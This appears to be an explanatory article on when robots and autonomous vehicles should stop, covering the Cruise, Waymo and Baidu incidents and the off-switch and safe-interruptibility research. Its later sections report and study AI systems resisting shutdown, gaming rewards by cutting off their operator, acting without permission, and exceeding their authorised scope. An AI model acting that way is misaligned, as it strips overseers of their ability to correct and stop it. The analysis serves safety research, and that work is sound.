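Suppose a warning has a 2 per cent chance of being real, and stopping would prevent 100 units of harm if the warning is real. Stopping then prevents 2 units on average, so it is worthwhile if it causes 1 unit of harm but not if it causes 5. The break-even probability is C/H, where C is the harm stopping causes and H is the harm it prevents if the warning is real. This is 1 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

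H includes only harm that a stop can still prevent, so the boy's injury in Orlando could not count as a reason to pause the show. C includes harm to people elsewhere, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a halted car.

Delay can change the answer in either direction. Suppose stopping costs 1 unit, and a three-second check would show for certain whether the danger is real, but 30 of the 100 units of harm would happen during the check. Stopping at once costs 1 unit. Checking first costs

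0.02 × (30 + 1) = 0.62 units

on average, because 98 times out of 100 there turns out to be no need to stop. If 60 units of harm would happen during the check, the average cost rises to 1.22 units, and the operator should stop immediately.

An operator who is unsure how bad the harm would be should use the average, which a small chance of disaster can raise sharply. Suppose the danger would usually cause 100 units of harm but has a one-in-five chance of causing 1,000. The average is 280 units, so if the danger has a 2 per cent chance of occurring, stopping prevents an average of 5.6 units. That justifies a stop that causes 5 units of harm, which would not be justified if the danger always caused 100. The operator should also use the average for C, the harm from stopping, because a stop may have a small chance of causing a disaster too.

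Irreversible harm deserves extra weight in deciding whether to stop a robot. This usually favours stopping, because a person can restart a robot that stopped for no reason but can't undo a death. The exception is when the stop itself can't be reversed, as when cutting a drone's motors in mid-air makes it fall. It also makes sense to prefer actions that leave other options open, such as having the drone hold its position so that it can still land later.

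### Cruise: the car that stopped and then pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In its order, quoted in a report filed by Cruise (2024), the department said the pull-over had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". According to Anchorage Daily News' *GM’s Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023), the department went further, saying the movement had likely worsened the pedestrian's injuries.

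The most detailed account of the cause comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Exponent found that the car hit the pedestrian at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped within two seconds. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to move to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the car's position and kept driving.

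The software stopped the car because of a fault in the left rear wheel, which was turning out of step with the others. Otherwise, the car could have gone on for as much as 100 feet (30 metres), according to an investigation quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was*.

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because another vehicle may hit a car standing in traffic. But the software had lost track of the pedestrian, and even a small chance that she was under the car should have outweighed the risk of standing still on a city street. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

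Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

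### San Francisco: hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them because of ordinary traffic. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

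Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for a reply. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but at about 5 p.m. the agents began to fall behind on requests. Some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo blames the backlog, but the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which may have made matters worse.

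A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose that 70 agents, the number Waymo says it has on duty at any time, each need 30 seconds to answer a request. They can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 150 a minute, about 7 per cent too many, 600 requests are waiting after an hour and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an agent, which leaves cars standing at junctions across the city.

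Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. More than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA. One was the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A 40-minute delay could easily kill a patient, though neither Waymo nor SFCTA mentions any injuries.

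Waiting for advice is a reasonable rule for one car, because other drivers can go round it. When many cars wait at once, they can also block the other routes, so the harm grows faster than the number of cars. A company that tests its rule on one car at a time will underestimate C.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can also handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

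Cars still got stranded after the changes. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Some idled until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours because they could no longer move by themselves (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones.

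In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after its cars blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Stopping was probably safer than driving into the water. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Pausing the service before the cars reached the water would have avoided both the danger of stopping there and the danger of driving in.

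### Wuhan: cars stopped on fast roads

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said at least 100 cars had stopped. Baidu had over 500 in the city, according to TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me*, so about a fifth of the fleet, or more, may have stopped.

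The Baidu robotaxis that froze in Wuhan did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police said everyone got out safely and nobody was injured. Online videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

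Police attributed the halt to a "system failure" and were still investigating. Baidu's customer service staff blamed network problems, according to EVMagz, but the company had not confirmed this. If the staff were right, the cars may have stopped because they lost contact with a server, much as a factory robot stops when its heartbeat signal times out. Stopping is a good response for a robot behind a fence, but in the middle lane of a ring road it leaves passengers in a stationary car among fast-moving traffic.

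### What can a machine do instead of halting?

An immediate halt is only one of several possible responses, and each alternative needs something that may have failed:

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Working brakes and sensors | The machine still reaches the person, though with less force |
| Hold position | Power and a safe place to wait | At Docklands, the drones lacked the thrust to hold against the wind |
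| Land | Clear ground below | The drone comes down on people or in water |
| Pull over | An accurate picture of the surroundings | Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian |
| Hand over to a person | A free operator, a working link and enough time | Waymo's remote agents fell behind |
| Stop in sequence | Control over the whole group | One machine blocks or hits the next |

Slowing down is useful when a warning is uncertain, because it reduces the possible harm while the system or its operator checks the warning. A car that halves its speed hits with a quarter of the energy and has more time to stop. Slowing down is usually less disruptive than a full stop, although a sudden drop in speed on a motorway can still cause a crash from behind.

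The order of stopping matters when machines travel close together. In a column of trucks, the gaps close if the leading truck brakes first and widen if the last one does. In the US Navy's tests, a stalled drone boat became an obstacle for the next one. Order also matters when machines restart. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking one another, so particular cars may have had to move first. That is hard to arrange if remote staff treat each car separately.

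Cruise designed its cars to respond to faults according to how much of the driving system still worked. With a minor fault, a car carried on until the end of the day. With a more serious one, it finished its trip and returned for repair. If its ability to drive was at risk, it pulled over. If the main system had partly failed, it slowed to a stop while steering away from places such as junctions. If the main system had failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

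This order is sensible because a badly damaged car should not attempt a complicated manoeuvre, but it covered only faults in the car itself. The car in the October collision had no degraded systems just before the impact, so it could pull over, but its software had the wrong location for the pedestrian. A car that has just hit something therefore needs a separate check before it moves. If it cannot determine where the person or object is, it should stay still and call for help.

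### How false stops lead people to disable safeguards

Unnecessary stops can injure people directly. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch investigation based on OSHA data, which found that sudden stops and other errors had given Waymo and Zoox test drivers sprains and whiplash. The cars often braked for debris that was not there. NHTSA closed an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars after the company presented data showing that software updates had made it less common, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

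False stops also weaken a safeguard because people learn to ignore it. Suppose a sensor halts a robot 20 times a shift, each stop takes three minutes to clear, and only one stop in 1,000 protects anybody. The workers lose an hour every shift and, at five shifts a week, may go ten weeks without seeing a useful stop. Eventually somebody is likely to cover the sensor or wire round it. That person saves time immediately, but the danger may fall on a colleague who doesn't know the sensor is disabled.

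A more sensitive safeguard can protect people less if its false alarms lead workers to disable it. In an invented example, a safeguard that detects 99 per cent of dangers, but that workers disable 30 per cent of the time, stops the robot in about 69 per cent of dangerous situations. One that detects only 90 per cent, but that workers disable just 1 per cent of the time because it gives few false alarms, stops the robot in about 89 per cent. The workers at Ajin responded similarly to frequent stoppages, by entering robot cells without using their locks.

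The company can discourage this by recording every false stop and removing its cause, for example by moving a sensor away from welding dust. It can also set the robot to slow down on a doubtful signal and halt only on a clear one. If a safeguard needs to be less sensitive, engineers should make the change openly and test it. Waymo did something like this when it gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they would request confirmation less often. The change reduces false stops, but it also removes some human checks at dark junctions, so Waymo needs to watch for more collisions there.

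### Should the rule simply be to stop every time?

A strong argument for a rule to always stop is that people under stress cannot reliably estimate p, H and C. A simple rule is also easier to teach and practise, and it protects junior workers from blame for interrupting production. Software can misjudge a situation too. If Cruise's car had been programmed to stay still after every collision, it would not have mattered that the car mistook the collision for a side impact or that its map was faulty.

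This argument is convincing for a robot arm bolted to the floor. If stopping causes a loss of 0.01 units and could prevent a loss of 100, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in 10,000. Almost any real worry passes that test, so there is no point in calculating, as long as the designer has kept the loss from stopping low.

The argument is weaker for machines in traffic or in the air, where the danger of stopping changes from one moment to the next. Stopping may be harmless in a car park but deadly on a ring road. In San Francisco, many driverless cars followed a simple, cautious rule to wait until an agent replied, and some of them blocked emergency crews. Even with a fixed rule, somebody still has to judge what the machine should do when it stops in these cases.

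An operator can still have a single button, with the single instruction to press it when in doubt, if the company decides in advance what the button does in each setting. On a fast road, it might make the car leave the traffic lane if the way is clear. After a collision, it might keep the car still. These responses must be simple enough to test, and the machine still needs a basic halt in case the planned response fails.

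In Orlando, drones had begun to fall by the time the pilot had to work out what a pause would do. Sky Elements could plan and rehearse a pause for each stage of a show, with a single command to trigger the pause. Its proposed changes do not include a quicker way to pause.

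## Would robots that pursue a learned goal accept being switched off?

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated test in which a drone had killed its operator. The drone's software was supposed to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person made the final decision on each attack. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that training had taught the software to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator when told "no-go". In his account, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders, according to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

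Hamilton soon said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force had run, but found no evidence for the story after Hamilton withdrew it. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, a claim that simple arithmetic can test.

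### Why a veto can become an obstacle

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. The drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if something prevents the vetoes. The scoring rule counts only destroyed sites, so each veto lowers the score by 10 points, whatever the operator's reason.

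A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator reduces the score for that option to 50, which is less than the score for obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still earns 100 points. The trainers have penalised one way of preventing vetoes without removing the reward for preventing them.

They could instead give the drone 10 points for each veto it obeys, so that it scores 100 either way. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* credits Stuart Armstrong with proposing this kind of compensation in 2015. The amount has to be exactly right, because at 12 points per veto the drone would gain by provoking vetoes.

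Hamilton's story also depends on what the drone does when no order arrives. If the drone may attack unless somebody objects, destroying the tower raises its score, but if it needs new approval for every attack, destroying the tower ends its chances of scoring, much as a robot stops when it loses its heartbeat signal. Requiring approval removes the reward for cutting off the operator, but the drone would still gain from anything that produced more approvals, such as misleading pictures of the target or a forged signal.

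This can happen only if the software can link the operator to the lost points, either because it has tried such attacks in simulation or because it can predict their effects. Patriot's software misidentified aircraft, but it had no score that a crew member could reduce.

### Has a physical robot ever done this?

There appears to be no public, verified case of a physical robot harming someone because that person was trying to stop it, although several videos seem to show this.

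In China, a humanoid kicked a remote control out of its engineer's hands during a demonstration, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. Nobody reported an injury, and the engineer picked up the remote and regained control. The developers have not announced a cause. The robot ended with something like a martial-arts bow, so the kicks may have been part of a programmed routine, and the engineer may have been standing too close. Nothing made public suggests that the software treated the remote as a threat to its task.

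Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a robot in a Russian electronics shop that kicked and swung at a customer who had shoved it. Some viewers thought it was a stunt. Infobae attributes most documented incidents of this kind to software or calibration faults. The article also describes a robot at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, that pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. An official report found that somebody had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line, so this was an accident, like the robot strikes in other factories.

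Weapons guided entirely by software may also have begun to kill people. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, summarises a New York Times report that such a drone killed three bystanders in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. The report describes a failed attack, not an attempt to avoid being switched off.

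Factory arms and show drones follow fixed programs and cannot decide whether to obey a person who tries to stop them. The lack of verified cases of robots resisting shutdown is therefore weak evidence about how robots that plan would behave.

### The off-switch game

A robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct, because being off would stop it from achieving its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's usual example is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for conditions under which a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

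They changed the goal. Their robot tries to benefit a particular person, but it is uncertain what would benefit them. It has three options:

- It can act immediately, which bypasses the person. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth

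0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the person always makes the right choice, they allow the good action and stop the bad one. Deferring to them is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 more units by waiting than by acting because the person prevents the harmful outcomes. In this game, the robot learns something about what the person wants when the person tries to press the switch, and it benefits from that information.

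Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always chooses correctly, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next-best option is the smaller of the expected benefit when the action is good and the expected harm when it is bad. In this example those are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is already certain whether the action would help or harm.

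Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting immediately as long as e is below 0.4. If the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth only 1, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

The limit depends on the robot's confidence. If p is the probability that the action is good, and p is at least one half, deferring is best when e is less than 1 − p. The robot leaves the decision to the person only if they would be wrong less often than its own best guess:

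| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Bypassing the person can be sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Unjustified confidence is dangerous because a robot that is 99 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time would bypass competent adults too.

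A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, people err less when more is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person chooses wrongly about 45 per cent of the time when 1 unit is at stake, but only 12 per cent of the time when 10 are. That would make deferring more attractive in serious cases. But emergencies also leave people less time to think, as the Patriot crews found, so their error rate could rise with the stakes.

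*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the person is fallible, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible would leave it unable to choose useful actions, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They studied a single decision in which the person was the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information, and then decide for itself.

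The theorem's most demanding condition is that the robot's goal must be the person's benefit. A robot trained on a simpler score may not have that goal. Hamilton's drone, for example, earned points for destroying sites, and a veto did not change how many points a site was worth. Uncertainty about which targets were real would not have made the operator's objections any more useful to the drone.

### When the robot has information the person lacks

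A robot has less reason to let a person switch it off when the person cannot see what the robot can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robot may then do better to bypass the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In their example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one, but the user does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

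| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, a user with version 1.0 refuses because they expect an average payoff of −1 from running the code. A user with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. Half the users have each version, so the average payoff is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. Old code is worth +3 or −1, which averages 1. For new code, the version 1.0 user still refuses and the version 2.0 user agrees, which averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes acting without permission, because the user, if asked, would have blocked old code that suited their computer.

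If the person knows everything the robot knows, or the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, the robot loses nothing by always deferring. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person only some of the missing information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can sometimes make a robot that acts optimally defer less often.

This matters when a machine has better sensors than its supervisor. A truck's laser scanner, for example, may detect something that a remote operator cannot see on camera. But "best" in these results means the highest average payoff, assuming that the robot interprets its observations correctly. A designer can accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75 to keep the decision with a person, and has good reason to if the machine might misclassify what it detects. Garber and colleagues also assume a single decision, a rational person and no loss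 of payoff from asking. The last assumption does not hold when a remote operator has a long queue of requests.

### Can a robot learn without learning to avoid the button?

The off-switch game concerns a robot that has already worked out the value of its options. A robot that is still learning raises a different problem, because each stop affects the rewards it learns from.

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the time each job takes, going outside gives an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, away from the place where people interrupt it, even though it has no representation of danger or death.

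In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong defined a safely interruptible robot as one whose own choices, after enough experience, approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. During an interruption, separate instructions take over, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the edge". The robot should learn about its task without treating these interruptions as part of it.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

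new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q available next]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets how quickly the estimate changes, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses the best next action, even if an interruption forces the robot to do something else. A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually takes, so forced actions affect its estimates.

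Suppose a robot can get a reward of 0.9 at every step in a room where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step in a room where somebody may send it back with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, an endless series of 0.9s is worth 1.8 and an endless series of 1s is worth 2. A robot using Q-learning learns to prefer the second room. But if interruptions happen there at least half the time, they reduce the room's value to less than 1.75, and a robot using Sarsa learns to stay in the first. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa update its estimate with an action the robot would normally have chosen, instead of the forced one.

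Orseau and Armstrong's proofs assume conditions that a physical robot may not meet. The number of possible situations must be finite, and the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other. A robot that falls downstairs may not be able to get back to the top. The robot must also try every action in every situation infinitely many times, and any distortion disappears only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised learner in a much wider range of environments, but they do not know whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible.

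The need to try everything conflicts with emergency stops. If an interruption always succeeded in some situation, the robot might never learn what it could have done there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the robot ignore some presses of the button, especially early on. In one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring a press is c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the chance is one in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the learning.

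An emergency stop can't be unreliable, because ISO requires it to override everything else. Engineers could train the robots in simulation with the unreliable button and fit a separate stop for emergencies, but the proof would not cover stops that always work.

Behaving as if no interruption will ever come also has a drawback, because the robot won't prepare for one. If it expected to lose power at 2 a.m., it could put down its load first. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions like this may require a completely different solution.

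### When stopping one robot changes what the others learn

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a group of robots can learn to avoid interruptions even if each one uses a safely interruptible method. In one example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars are rewarded for speed and penalized for driving too close together. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. The cars can therefore learn to avoid interruptions by staying close together.

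Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. It loses a little reward for the short gap but gains more because Adam no longer brakes. If Adam later needs to slow down on a snowy road, he is afraid to brake, even though his brake still works. Bob's car learned this entirely from interruptions to Adam's car, as Bob never interrupted his own.

Interrupting one robot can change what another learns, because the other may not be able to tell why its rewards have changed. Suppose two robots each receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same aisle and 0 otherwise. The second robot chooses aisle A 80 per cent of the time, so the first averages 0.8 in aisle A and 0.2 in aisle B. An operator then interrupts the second robot in half the steps and sends it to B. The first robot's average falls to 0.4 in A and rises to 0.6 in B. If the first robot can't see the second's choices, it learns to choose B,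 even though the operator never interrupted it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues offer two solutions. In one, every robot observes what all the others do and learns the value of each combination of actions. The first robot then records that A is worth 1 when the other also chooses A, regardless of how often an operator intervenes. This works with Q-learning, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots with five possible actions each have nearly 10 million combinations in every situation.

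The less demanding solution is to send every robot a signal after each step indicating whether anybody interrupted any of them. If somebody did, all the robots discard their data from that step. In the aisle example, the first robot would keep only the data from uninterrupted steps and again estimate A at 0.8.

Discarding data can also mislead the robots. If an operator pressed the button only after a robot had reached a ledge, deleting those steps would remove the evidence that the robot's action led there. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this in their proof by assuming that an interruption depends on the situation before an action, not on its result.

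The method also wastes a larger share of the data as the group grows. If an operator interrupts each robot independently in 1 per cent of steps, a group of 100 keeps about 37 per cent of its data, but a group of 500 keeps less than 1 per cent. Discarding a robot's data only when an interruption could have affected it might reduce the waste, but the published proof does not cover that.

The method of El Mhamdi and colleagues has other limits. Its robots store their estimates in tables, and the neural networks used in many modern systems are left for later work. As in Orseau and Armstrong's method, the robots ignore some interruptions during learning. The method can protect a group from an operator who uses interruptions to teach other robots bad habits, but only if every robot receives a truthful signal. A Byzantine robot that concealed its interruptions would undermine this protection.

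### How much do tests of today's systems prove?

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some language models, the programs behind chatbots, interfere with shutdown in tests. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the same behaviour in a model controlling a robot dog. According to OpenAI, software agents it was evaluating in July 2026 exceeded their authorised scope and attacked another company's systems. Exceeding a limit is different from resisting shutdown, but people who work beside a robot depend on it to stay within its limits and to stop when told.

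Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that researchers designed the shutdown tests to produce this behaviour. Schlatter and colleagues used one kind of task, and continuing it would have done no significant harm. Thorstad thinks the problem lay largely with one of the 13 models. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers in which clearer instructions, or an explanation of why the shutdown was needed, eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

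Thorstad also questions the theory, arguing that avoiding shutdown may help a system achieve one goal but conflict with others it may have, such as respecting people's wishes. The coffee example shows only that a robot whose sole goal is to get coffee would have a reason to resist shutdown.

These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the tests, which is the inference Thorstad mainly disputes. He expects even sceptics to accept that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. That is enough to matter for workplace safety, because a robot that keeps moving after someone has told it to stop can crush a person even if its task is harmless and it has no wider aim.

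The effect of clearer instructions suggests that some of the resistance came from confusion about which order had priority, which designers can fix in advance. But someone who sees a colleague in danger has no time to explain why the robot should stop. Palisade also reports that, in simulation, explicit instructions reduced the robot dog's resistance but did not eliminate it. Its test is a demonstration, so it shows that a physical machine can behave this way, but not how often robots at work would.

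### What a hardware stop settles

Pressing a stop that works independently of the control program halts the robot even if its learned goal gives it a reason to resist. Nobody has to establish what the robot has learned.

El Mhamdi and colleagues call installing a kill switch "no technical challenge", which is roughly true for an arm bolted to the floor but much less true for a drone swarm or a humanoid.

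Even a perfect stop circuit does nothing until a person decides to use it; Adam, for example, had a working brake. A learning system that receives more reward when nobody intervenes could come to favour situations where stopping it looks dangerous, such as carrying loads higher or flying closer to other drones, even if it has no representation of the button. An operator who relies on the robot's own reports may also not realise that a stop is needed.

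The circuit also has a limited effect. If the controlling program runs on a server, cutting power to one robot leaves the program running, possibly with other robots under its control. When the robot restarts, it will have the same goal and learned behaviour unless somebody changes them.

Engineers can check for Adam's problem without knowing what a robot has learned. They can record how often a fleet is in a position where everyone could stop it safely, and compare that figure before and after each round of training. If the figure falls while operators are using the stop often, the engineers should suspect that the stops are changing what the robots learn, and suspend training until they find the cause.
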